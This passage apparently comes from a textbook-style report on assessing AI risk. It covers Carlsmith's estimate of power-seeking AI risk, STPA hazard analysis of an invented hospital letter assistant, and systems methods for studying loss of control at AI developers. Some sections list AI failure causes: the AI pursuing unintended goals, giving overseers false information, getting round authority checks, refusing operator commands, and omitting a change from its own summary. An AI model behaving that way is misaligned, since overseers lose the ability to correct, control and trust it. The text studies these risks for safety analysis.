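Carlsmith reported about 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The main objection is that long chains of estimates tend to produce low probabilities whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". When people estimate a late stage, they often fail to imagine that all the earlier ones have already happened. They also hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and they forget other routes to the same result. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance at each of six stages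 on the way to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. A candidate who had survived the first few stages was clearly stronger than he had looked at the start, though one surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong.

A little caution at each step can also change the final estimate a lot. Someone who thought each of six premises was 98% likely, but wrote down 90% to be modest, would report a 53% chance that all six hold, when their real view implied 89%.

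The usual reply is that the multiplication is valid and the objection is to the numbers people put into it. Carlsmith correctly asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, but he could still have estimated those probabilities badly. A reader can check by merging his third, fourth and fifth premises, whose probabilities multiply to about 10%, and directly estimating the chance that such systems would disempower humanity if they existed and everyone had strong reasons to use them. A reader whose direct estimate is 40% has either put some of the premises too low or the merged estimate too high, and has reason to reconsider both.

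Dividing a risk into steps also shows where people disagree. One critic may think that safe systems will be easy to build, and another that people would regain control after the first disaster. But dividing the risk does not make them agree. Open Philanthropy asked several reviewers for their own estimates, and the answers ranged from far below 1% to well above 50%.

The objection that the estimate leaves out some paths to catastrophe is fair if someone reads the 5% as the total existential risk from AI, because Carlsmith estimated only the risk from systems that seek power. His figure is best understood as a summary of one careful person's judgement. The six steps make that judgement easier to criticise than the 5% alone would be, but they don't make it a measurement.

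### Other ways to divide a risk

People who study natural disasters divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the people and buildings it would affect, and vulnerability is how badly it would affect them, which depends on such things as shelters and evacuation plans. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, recommend the same division for AI and say it is particularly useful for general-purpose systems, whose risks are hard to analyse before or after release. They use "hazard" more broadly than Leveson and Thomas do, to cover the source of a possible harm, its strength and often its probability.

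Each component suggests a different remedy. Nobody can stop an eruption, but a government can refuse building permits near the volcano or prepare an evacuation. When the hazard is a technology, governments can sometimes remove it, as countries did when they banned asbestos.

For the letter assistant, suppose that one letter in 1,000 wrongly lists a stopped drug, that the hospital sends 50,000 letters a year, and that 2% of the wrong letters injure someone (these numbers are also invented). That makes 50 wrong letters and one injury a year. If a national health service used the same assistant to send five million letters a year, there would be about 100 injuries. As the technology spreads, an assessor can revise the estimate by updating only the number of letters. The hospital could also reduce vulnerability without changing the model, for instance by phoning patients who take many drugs.

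Zanotti and colleagues offer the division as a guide to reducing risk, not as a formula. Multiplying the three numbers works here only because the injury rate stays the same as the number of letters increases. If the assistant spread so far that pharmacists could no longer query every doubtful letter, greater exposure would raise vulnerability, and multiplying the old figures would underestimate the risk. An assessor also cannot count exposure in uses that nobody has thought of yet.

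Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, return to dividing the product into parts. CENTRY is a proposed system that would watch an AI product in use and keep estimating how much of its risk comes from each of three sources:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(models)

R is the expected harm over a given period. CENTRY would infer the three terms from the product's behaviour and restrict a component that used too much of its "risk budget".

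Banerjee and Raju describe the sum as a restricted first approximation. They do not claim that the three sources are independent, or that behaviour alone can show how much each contributes. The user's rating procedure determines how any harm from interactions is divided among the three.

This can mislead the person deciding what to repair. In an invented example, out-of-date drug data alone would cause one unit of expected harm, and so would a weak model alone. Together they cause ten, because the weak model doesn't flag the outdated entries. An even split assigns five units to each. A manager relying on that split would expect new data to leave five units of harm, but it would leave only one. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add terms for interactions and for other sources such as human oversight, but someone would still have to find out which interactions matter.

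### When an estimate is usable

A numerical estimate is most trustworthy when assessors know the steps, have seen similar cases before and can measure its inputs. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to cybercrime and biological weapons, with very different results. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number, so they used the method to identify what evidence was missing.

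Even for cybercrime, the starting figure is rough. The estimate uses global losses of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. The two figures cover different things, but an assessor who used reported losses as the baseline would start with a figure about one-thirtieth as large. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative values.

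The hospital can better estimate the risk of a letter naming the wrong drug. It knows how an error in a draft could reach a patient, and it has past cases to draw on because doctors made the same kind of mistake before the assistant existed. It can also measure some of the steps, such as how often pharmacists query a letter. The chance that the next update will introduce a new fault is much harder to estimate, because it depends on work inside the developer's company. Estimates of the chance that humanity will lose control of AI are weaker still, because nobody can check any of the inputs against experience.

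An estimate too rough to show whether a risk is acceptable can still help with choosing a safeguard. In the letter example, both paths to harm pass through the doctor who signs. Halving the share of errors that the doctor misses would therefore halve the total risk, from 26% to 13%, whatever the other four rates were. Halving the share that the pharmacist misses would reduce the total only to 21%, because the patient's copy never reaches the pharmacist. Both figures assume that the remaining errors are no harder for the next person to catch, which the hospital would have to test.

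## Carrying out a system-theoretic hazard analysis

An assessor has to identify a chain of events before multiplying the probabilities along it. When the hospital estimated the harm from a faulty update, it could easily have overlooked that patients keep a copy of the letter. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such chains, but it does not produce probabilities.

### The accident model behind STPA

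STPA applies Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when inadequate control lets a system leave its safe limits, whereas older models treat an accident as the end of a chain of failures. Control can be inadequate because a part breaks. It can also be inadequate when every part works as specified, because of a missing requirement, a misunderstanding between two teams or a badly designed incentive.

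Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Pilots slow a jet on the runway with thrust reversers, which would be dangerous in the air, so the software blocks them until its sensors indicate a landing. This aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed blocked. The pilots expected them to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment.

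In this model, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about its state. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of what the process is doing. In a person, this is a mental model. In Moscow, the software's process model represented the aircraft as still in the air, while the pilots' mental model was that the reversers were open. Both models were wrong, and the commands based on them made the situation worse.

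Leveson and Thomas hold that STAMP covers every cause included in the older models, since a chain of failures is a special case of inadequate control. But an analyst can find some inadequate control behind any accident, so it would be hard to disprove the model with accident records. It makes more sense to judge STAMP by what analysts find when they use it.

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses, hazards and system boundary, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and writes loss scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. The analyst often has to revise earlier steps while working on later ones. The following analysis of the letter assistant is invented and much shorter than a real one.

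### Losses, hazards and the boundary

The hospital starts by asking the people affected what they could not accept losing. Patients, hospital doctors and family doctors might agree on four losses:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or is injured.
- **L-2:** A patient's medical information reaches someone who has no right to it.
- **L-3:** Hospital doctors lose time that they need for patients.
- **L-4:** Family doctors stop trusting the hospital's letters.

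None of these mentions the AI. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name parts or causes at this stage. If the hospital had written "the model invents a drug", its analyst would probably have focused on the model and missed the case where an accurate letter goes to the wrong practice.

The hazards are states of the whole system, and each one refers back to the losses it could cause:

- **H-1:** A letter that misstates a patient's treatment has left the hospital (L-1, L-4).
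- **H-2:** A letter containing one patient's details has gone to another patient's doctor (L-2, L-4).
- **H-3:** A patient is at home and the family doctor lacks the information needed to continue treatment safely (L-1, L-4).
- **H-4:** Checking and correcting drafts takes doctors longer than writing the letters themselves would (L-3).

A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a crash, but Leveson and Thomas do not count it as a hazard because aircraft have to fly. This condition causes problems for a general-purpose model, though it seems pedantic for a hospital letter.

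The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that every letter must describe the patient's treatment correctly when it leaves. A further constraint is that if a wrong letter has left, the hospital must find out and reach the family doctor before the patient comes to harm.

The boundary includes everything the hospital's managers can change, including the assistant's connection to patients' records and the terms they request from the developer. Model training and the family doctor's decisions lie outside it, but the analyst still shows both in the diagram because commands and information cross the boundary.

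### The control structure

Analysts usually draw the control structure as a diagram, with authority decreasing from top to bottom. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The table gives the same information for the letter assistant.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Release an update, change a safeguard, withdraw a version | Its own test results, and any reports that customers send |
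| Hospital IT | The assistant | Set the instructions, connect the patient record, switch the assistant off | Usage figures, and complaints from doctors |
| Hospital doctor | The assistant and the letter | Request a draft, edit it, approve or reject it | The draft, and the patient's record |
| Assistant | The text of the draft | Include, omit or phrase an item | Data from the patient's record |
| Family doctor | The patient's treatment at home | Prescribe, change or stop a drug | The patient's symptoms and test results |

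The hospital has no authority over the family doctor, so the diagram shows the finished letter as information passing between them, not as a command or feedback. Leveson and Thomas allow for such sideways arrows.

An arrow marked as a command doesn't mean that the receiver will follow it. Hospital IT can instruct the assistant to list only current drugs, but the draft may still include an old one. Not following a command is sometimes acceptable. For example, pilots may ignore an instruction from air traffic control if following it would endanger the aircraft.

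According to Leveson and Thomas, just drawing the structure can expose flaws. Here the developer and hospital IT can both change how the assistant writes, but neither automatically learns what the other has done. The family doctor is well placed to notice a wrong letter, but can only phone the ward, which cannot change the assistant either.

### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then asks when each command would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.

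The last possibility does not apply to the command "the hospital doctor approves the draft", because approving one letter has no duration. It would apply to a standing approval, for example if the hospital later let a senior doctor approve a whole category of routine letters in advance, and these went out unread until the doctor withdrew the approval.

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
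|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The doctor does not approve a correct draft when the patient has gone home on a drug that needs a blood test within days | H-3 |
| Given | The doctor approves a draft that lists a drug the ward has stopped | H-1 |
| Given | The doctor approves a draft that contains another patient's details | H-2 |
| Too early | The doctor approves the draft before the ward has entered a final change of dose | H-1 |
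| Too late | The doctor approves the draft after the patient's first visit to the family doctor | H-3 |
| Kept up too long | A standing approval stays in force after the category has begun to include patients with complicated drug changes | H-1 |
| Ended too soon | The doctor withdraws a standing approval when nobody is on duty to check the letters one by one | H-3 |

The first row is easy to forget. A letter that never arrives can also injure a patient, so a manager worried about the AI could cause harm by telling doctors to hold back any draft they doubt.

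H-4 does not appear because approval is not the step that takes the time. It would come up under "request a draft", for instance when a doctor requests one for a case so complicated that correcting the draft takes longer than writing from scratch.

Each entry describes the actual situation, not what the doctor believes. "The doctor approves a draft because she thinks the list is right" would mix the unsafe action with its cause, which belongs in the next step. The analyst keeps an entry even when a safeguard exists. A pharmacist may catch the stopped drug, but STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the pharmacist misses it. The hospital can rank the entries by the losses they lead to, but not by how likely they are.

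Leveson and Thomas call the four possibilities provably complete. This claim is about the categories, and an analyst can still miss situations that belong in them. Someone who had never worked on a ward might not know that doses change at the last minute, and so leave that entry out.

### Two loss scenarios

Suppose the current version of the model adds "please check" beside any drug whose status is unclear in the record. Doctors rely on those words and read unmarked lines quickly. The developer then releases a version that most customers prefer because it writes smoother text. When a drug's status is unclear, this version decides it without adding the warning, and is usually right. The screen looks the same, and nobody tells the doctors. One of them sees a list with no warnings, assumes that every item is certain, and approves a letter that includes a drug that had been stopped.

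The doctor followed the usual procedure, with a mental model that described the previous version. The analyst can derive this safety requirement from the scenario:

*Before approving a draft from a new version of the model, a doctor must know how that version treats unclear entries.*

The requirement leaves the solution open, as Leveson and Thomas recommend for constraints. The hospital could keep the old version until it has tested the new one and briefed its doctors. It could also have conventional software add the warnings, so they no longer depend on the model. The second solution is probably better, since busy doctors will not remember every briefing.

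Now suppose doctors notice the stopped drugs and delete them from the drafts. The software saves only the final letter. Hospital IT counts corrected drafts as approved, so its approval rate of 97% (an invented figure) looks excellent. When a wrong letter does get out, the family doctor phones the ward, which corrects only that patient's record. None of this reaches the developer, whose own tests contain no such cases, so the next version has the same fault.

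The unsafe control action here is the developer's, since it releases a version that still lists stopped drugs. The missing piece is feedback, so the requirement is:

*When doctors keep making the same kind of correction, the people who can change the assistant must find out.*

Meeting this requirement could expose patients' information (L-2), because corrections contain medical details and would go to an outside company. The hospital would have to remove anything that identifies a patient before sending them. It also cannot force the developer to act on the reports, but it can ask for a contract that requires the developer to respond, and meanwhile it can change its own instructions to the model.

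In both scenarios a controller gives an unsafe command because its information is wrong or missing. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to look for safe commands that are not carried out as given. For example, the doctor deletes the stopped drug and approves the letter, but the software sends the unedited version. An assessor who wanted probabilities could add any of these scenarios to a fault tree as a new branch.

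### PHASE, an adaptation for AI

Engineers developed STPA for equipment that does not acquire new abilities. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

| | Sepsis alert | Insulin dosing | Text-to-image platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies before they suspect it | Adjust doses for each patient in an artificial pancreas | Help artists make storyboards for videos |
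| Type of AI | Linear regression | Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward | Generative models that turn text into images |
| Human role | A doctor makes the decision | No person approves each dose | An artist uses the system as a tool |
| Main sources | A published paper and conversations with its developers | Regular meetings over several months with two researchers | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

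The analysis used three boundaries for each system, giving nine control diagrams in total. The boundaries follow stages of work, such as preparing the data, building the model and using the product. A boundary around the model alone would have been less useful, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them.

The three cases involved three kinds of loss. Safety-critical losses include the death of a baby or a diabetic patient. Performance-related losses include wasted time and a doctor's damaged reputation. Sociotechnical losses include lost privacy, lost autonomy and a narrower range of people in generated images. Ordinary STPA already lets analysts include any loss that somebody finds unacceptable, so the three kinds work mainly as a checklist, which can still be useful. For example, the hospital's list above has no entry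 for a letter that describes a patient as "difficult" and leads later doctors to take her complaints less seriously. An analyst looking for sociotechnical losses might have added one.

A more substantial change concerns who controls whom. Rismani and colleagues drew the sepsis alert's clinical diagram in two ways, with the same software in both. In one, doctors are free to ignore an alarm, so the alarm is feedback and the doctor sits at the top. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, so it is in effect a command and the alert system sits above the doctor. The letter assistant could similarly move above the doctor if managers set a letter quota that left doctors no time to disagree with a draft.

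The text-to-image case is the clearest example of what an analyst can find outside the model. For the data stage alone, Rismani and colleagues listed 22 unsafe control actions, many of them involving two teams at the company. The team responsible for ethical requirements has too many reviews and delivers its requirements late, so the product team goes ahead with old or default filters. A test of the filter could show that it lets harmful images through, but not that the cause was an overloaded review team. They also found that filters built around English words might affect how language changes, a hazard they had not seen anyone else describe.

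The insulin case was closer to traditional engineering. All 17 unsafe control actions for the working device concerned too much or too little insulin, and none directly concerned a social or ethical risk. The diagram treats the glucose monitor as a controller that issues the command "monitor glucose level", although the monitor's reading looks more like feedback by the handbook's definitions. Leveson and Thomas say that such mix-ups usually matter little, because the analyst looks for missing or wrong feedback in the last step anyway.

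Rismani and colleagues also added a class of loss scenario in which a system's capabilities change and its safeguards do not keep up. The cause may be retraining, an update or a new use. They consider this class unique to AI and say that traditional STPA does not typically cover it. This is slightly overstated, because an analyst using the ordinary method could reach the first hospital scenario by asking whether the doctor's mental model was out of date. The added class is still useful because it prompts the analyst to ask that question again after every update.

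These analyses are predictions, and nobody has yet compared them with what happens in use. The sepsis alert was running in the background for research, without doctors acting on it, and the insulin algorithm was still in development. One researcher did most of the analysis, and colleagues and outside experts reviewed it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and recommend that several different analysts compare their lists.

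### Causes of lost control that are specific to AI

An analyst who knows hospitals well may not know how AI systems go wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts to help such analysts. The analyst carries out STPA as usual and consults the table when writing loss scenarios. The summary below groups some of the paper's causes by the part of the control loop they affect. The hospital examples are invented.

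| Part of the control loop | Causes specific to AI | Possible example for the letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How the human controller decides | People depend on the AI too much to switch it off, drop precautions after a quiet period, or react too slowly | The hospital has dismissed its typists and cannot go back |
| The controller's picture of the AI | An update changes the AI, its abilities differ from what people think, conditions change, or it behaves better in tests than in use | A ward starts treating children, whose doses follow different rules |
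| The AI system itself | It pursues other goals than its designers intended, or gives the right goals the wrong priority | The instruction to keep letters short outweighs the instruction to mention stopped drugs |
| Feedback and the delivery of commands | The AI gives its overseers false information, or gets round the check on who is giving orders | The assistant's summary of its changes leaves one out |

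Some of these causes are much more speculative than others. Hospitals already depend on software that they cannot easily switch off, whereas Barrett and colleagues draw on another author's argument for the possibility that an AI might reject its operator as an impostor. The table lists the causes together without estimating their likelihood. That is consistent with STPA, but a hospital with limited time would have to decide which ones to take seriously.

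An AI might refuse a command that would be dangerous to obey because it understands the system better than its human controller does. Barrett and colleagues list this as a possible loss of control, even though the refusal might prevent an accident. A pilot who ignores air traffic control is in a similar position, but the pilot has recognised authority to do so and can explain the decision afterwards to people who know how to judge it.

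Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags plans for bombings. In one scenario, an overseer adds a keyword to the agent's instructions. The agent then judges all messages differently and gets worse at detecting real threats. In another, the people who check samples of the agent's work miscalculate its error rate, so they make the wrong correction or none. The researchers found the table straightforward to use, but they had written it themselves and made up the case.

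The table covers one basic arrangement, or "archetype", in which people supervise a system containing AI while it is in operation. Barrett and colleagues list what they left out:

- several AI agents that interact
- AI that improves itself or changes its own training
- systems with no single controller
- controllers that are themselves AI, or a person assisted by AI
- managers and regulators above the immediate controller
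- effects of one AI system on another
- people who deliberately undermine control.

The letter assistant fits the basic arrangement as long as the analyst looks at only one hospital and the doctor doesn't use a second AI to check the drafts, which would make the controller partly AI. The underlying model fits even less well, because the developer, its customers and several regulators each control part of what it does, and one customer's output can become another's input. The omitted archetypes therefore cover most of what makes a general-purpose model hard to assess.

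Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether their approach could work for an AI far more capable than people. If nobody could control such a system, no effective control structure would exist for it. They add that trying to draw one might at least show the designers that they should not build the system.

### The boundary of an open-ended system

The hospital could draw its boundary fairly easily because the letter assistant has one job, but a text-to-image platform isn't limited to one. Rismani and colleagues found a boundary around "use of the demo" too vague to determine whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. They therefore drew the boundary around making and sharing one output, a storyboard that a filmmaker shows to a client. Someone inside this boundary can control the spread of false or harmful content through the choice of prompts, the safety filters and the decision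 to publish.

This looks very much like dividing the technology by use. Analysts who set out to study the whole system faced the same open-ended list of uses that complicates sector-by-sector assessment, and they also dealt with it by choosing one use.

There is a good case that the assessment is again divided by use. The storyboard analysis reveals little about someone who uses the same platform to fake a photograph of a damaged car for an insurance claim. That use would need a new analysis, as would every other use thought worth examining.

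The choice of use also affected the earlier stages. For all three text-to-image boundaries, Rismani and colleagues used the same six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They drew these from what artists, software engineers and specialists in responsible AI said they valued. The analysis identified non-consensual sexual images as a hazard, but none of the six losses explicitly covers harm to the person depicted. Analysts who had started with insurers or schoolchildren would probably have listed different losses, and might have looked for different faults in the training data.

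Rismani and colleagues reply that an analyst can draw several boundaries and still keep the whole system in view. Their boundaries share commands and feedback, so an analyst can follow a hazard from one into another. For example, the filter threshold that the product team sets when assembling the platform later determines which of the filmmaker's prompts fail. Someone who combined finished reports from separate assessors could easily miss that connection. Many uses also share the data and integration stages, so an analyst studying insurance fraud could reuse much of the work on those stages, add new losses, and draw one new boundary around the making of false claims.

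How far this reply works for a general-purpose model depends on how the model's uses affect one another. Suppose ten sectors use the same model. If they are connected only through the developer, there are ten connections to examine. If the sectors can also affect each other directly, there are another 45 pairs to examine (10 × 9 / 2).

STPA handles connections through the developer well because they consist of commands and feedback. An analyst who compared the hospital's diagram with the bank's would find the command "release an update" in both, and could see that one update might disrupt the hospital and the bank at once. Direct connections are harder to analyse because they can arise without a command, as when a patient attaches her discharge letter to a complaint about loan charges. The analyst could draw the letter as a sideways arrow, but only after learning that patients do this, and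 an analyst at the hospital has little reason to study how banks handle complaints. Somebody would also need access to both diagrams, which belong to different organisations.

The developer has to choose a use to identify hazards. A hazard must lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions, and a single harmful use is enough to show this without a complete list of uses. But a hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in, and that depends on the use. "The model has written something false" fails this second condition for the same reason as "aircraft in flight", because a novelist may have asked for false text. It becomes a hazard only when somebody specifies a use in which the text must be true, such as a discharge letter.

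Other hazards pass the test without any mention of a use. One is "Customers are unknowingly running a version that differs from the one they tested", since neither a hospital nor a bank ever needs to be in that position. Another is "A customer has found a serious fault and the developer has not heard of it". A developer could analyse hazards like these once for everybody who uses the model. Hazards in what the model writes still need a separate analysis for each use, because the developer cannot define them without knowing whether the reader is a family doctor, a bank's customer or a judge.

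## Comparing what the methods find, miss and cost

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI developer to look for hazards inside the organisation. Their results give an idea of what each method finds. Studies that try several methods on one system are needed to learn whether older methods would have found the same things.

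### STECA and FRAM

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis, is meant for systems that exist only as a written plan. The analyst uses the plan to list every controller, the commands it may give and the feedback it receives. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the plan assigns every safety duty, and whether the controllers coordinate.

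Suppose the hospital's policy on the letter assistant reads, "Doctors check every draft. Hospital IT may switch the assistant off. Staff must report faults." An analyst using STECA would notice that the policy assigns nobody to receive the reports and doesn't specify how hospital IT would learn that it should switch the assistant off. The hospital may have settled both points informally, but a new employee could not learn that from the policy.

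The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), from a 2012 book by Erik Hollnagel, is used to find how ordinary variation in work can add up to harm when nothing has failed. The analyst divides the work into activities, which FRAM calls functions, and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. Variation in one function can pass to another that depends on its output. The analyst then considers what would happen if several functions were at the lax end of their acceptable range at once.

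On a busy day at the hospital, the pharmacist may enter a final change of dose a little late, and the doctor may request the draft a little early and read it a little faster than usual. Each of these is normal, but together they can produce a letter with the old dose. An analyst using STPA could find the same error through the entry "approves the draft too early". FRAM has the advantage of drawing attention to the full ward, which makes all three more likely on the same day.

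### Three analyses of a generic AI developer

In Carlucci and colleagues' scenario, a company uses its own AI agent to write code for internal systems. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes to those systems in time to prevent serious harm. They assume the company already has common safeguards, including human code review, restricted permissions and an incident procedure.

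STECA requires a plan, and AI developers do not publish one. The researchers therefore wrote their own from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the EU AI Act. They first built a control structure from these documents and recorded whatever was missing. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

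The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents described technical safeguards in some detail but often left out who was responsible for them:

- Four duties had no named holder. They were maintaining the policy on access, assessing and summarising catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the AI, and reporting incidents.
- The documents named four mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent, but nobody who writes those rules and keeps them up to date.
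- One named officer could expand the use of a model before a full audit, but no one had a matching power to reduce it.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that a duty missing from the public record may still be assigned to someone inside the company. The 50 gaps are therefore omissions from documents, and not necessarily dangers. Some still matter, though. For example, California law requires the assessments and summaries of catastrophic risk, so outsiders have good reason to expect to learn who carries them out.

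Using STPA, the team identified eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the model's real abilities. In one loss scenario, the company's safety staff correctly decide to stop the agent, but the approval procedure takes so long that the harm happens first. No test of the agent would reveal this, because the delay is in the company's procedure.

The FRAM analysis had six functions. One of them, setting policies and permissions, influenced four others: developing software, generating code, adding it to the codebase and overseeing the agent. Over several months, managers might grant more exceptions to the permissions, keep the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows, and forget to revise the agent's instructions after an upgrade. Each decision looks reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster drives them all, so the safeguards weaken together.

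Suppose, as an invented example, that four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous changes, and that their misses are independent. The chance that all four miss the same change is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If every miss rate rises to 20%, that chance becomes 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000. The whole system now misses 16 times as many dangerous changes, but a manager who reviewed one safeguard would see only that its miss rate had doubled.

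The three methods' findings also complement each other. STECA showed that nobody was publicly responsible for updating the rules, and FRAM showed what could happen if nobody did. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest using STECA first, then STPA and then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel. Since a safety framework written once cannot reveal drift, they also want developers to regularly report figures such as the number and age of exceptions to permissions. Developers would publish the totals and give an auditor the details in confidence.

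### Why they rejected the older methods

Carlucci and colleagues considered several component methods and used none of them. They argue that fault trees and event trees trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Failure mode and effects analysis covers one component at a time. A hazard and operability study assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent.

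They also rejected probability estimates. There is no accepted way to divide loss of control into steps that an assessor can quantify, no catastrophic case has occurred that could provide a base rate, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are still immature.

The argument against probabilities is the more convincing. Carlsmith divided a related risk into six steps, but he had to estimate their probabilities using his own judgement. The argument against component methods is weaker because, as Ericson noted, a fault tree can include people, procedures and timing. "The approval procedure takes too long" could be an event in such a tree, but the analyst would have to think of it first. STPA helps with that by requiring the analyst to consider whether each command might come too late. Carlucci and colleagues did not try the rejected methods on their imaginary company, so they cannot say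 how much those methods would have missed.

The researchers also acknowledge that public documents describe how people are supposed to work, whereas FRAM is designed for observing how they actually work. They did not rank their findings because they had no data on how often the problems occur or how much harm they do. They expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. The team used a language model to generate many of the candidate scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered.

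### Studies that compare the methods directly

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with both main component methods. They had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart write safety requirements for the software controllers of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning. One example of such a requirement is that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. They divided the students into three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, one on each system, after two hours of training per method.

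| | STPA | Failure mode and effects analysis | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all the requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Average share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA users produced the most requirements but took the longest. Per minute of work, they reported about 10% more requirements than users of failure mode and effects analysis and about 45% more than users of fault trees. Part of STPA's lead over failure mode and effects analysis therefore comes from the extra time.

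The experiment does not show whether each method found dangers that the others missed. If each did, a company would do better to use two methods than to use only the best-performing one. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. The shares in the second row add up to 160%, so the methods overlapped in the types they covered.

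The experiment also did not test whether the requirements would have prevented real accidents. The students had little experience with safety analysis, and each group merged its members' results into one list per task, so there were only three lists for each method. The result is modest evidence that STPA helps beginners find more requirements for fairly simple software.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that independent teams had already assessed with standard methods. The specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, in design, requirements, operations and the way people worked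 with the equipment. The organisers then compared both sets of results with safety events from actual use that neither group had known about.

That last comparison makes the project more persuasive than a count of requirements would. But the STPA teams had the advantage of going second, and the project did not include a new team using fault trees, which might also have found something. The main findings come from the participants' own surveys and reviews. Thomas, the first author, also co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they made that judgement after its two famous crashes.

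The two sources also differ on how much time STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* describes comparisons in which STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods, whereas the students needed 23% to 32% longer with STPA. Both could be true. A full set of component analyses for an aircraft is an enormous job, and the regulators in the aviation project complained that the standard methods are burdensome. The students' two-hour exercise on a train door did not involve that much work, and as beginners they also had to learn an unfamiliar kind of diagram.

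There is less direct evidence for AI systems. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development process and the detailed workings of the machine learning. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complicated and took longer. The level of detail in the diagram affects what the analyst finds, so a system-level analysis may be incomplete. Neither this paper nor Rismani and colleagues' three case studies show how STPA compares with a component method. The case studies had no second team using failure mode and effects analysis on the sepsis alert or the insulin algorithm.

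### Google's pilot

Google has used STPA to prevent failures of its online services. In a pilot study that Google described in 2021, two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Finding them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", according to Google's account, which Mylius quotes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work. A single major failure of a large service could easily cost more than that work, so the pilot seems well worth the expense, provided the four incidents really were preventable.

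*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, describes an incident from 2021. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service may use, and a program lowers the limit when a service consistently uses less. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a cut. It waited several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage.

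In this example, engineers had taken great care over how the program calculated a new limit but understood much less about where its information came from. A test of the calculation would have passed, but an analyst using STPA would have listed the program's commands and feedback, and would then have had to consider what happens when the usage figure is wrong. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that later analyses each took weeks of engineers' time and found hundreds of scenarios, which Google dealt with before any caused an outage.

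Smaller analyses take less time. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes how three people analysed a programme that curates training materials about generative AI. They met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. A hospital could spare that much staff time to analyse the letter assistant.

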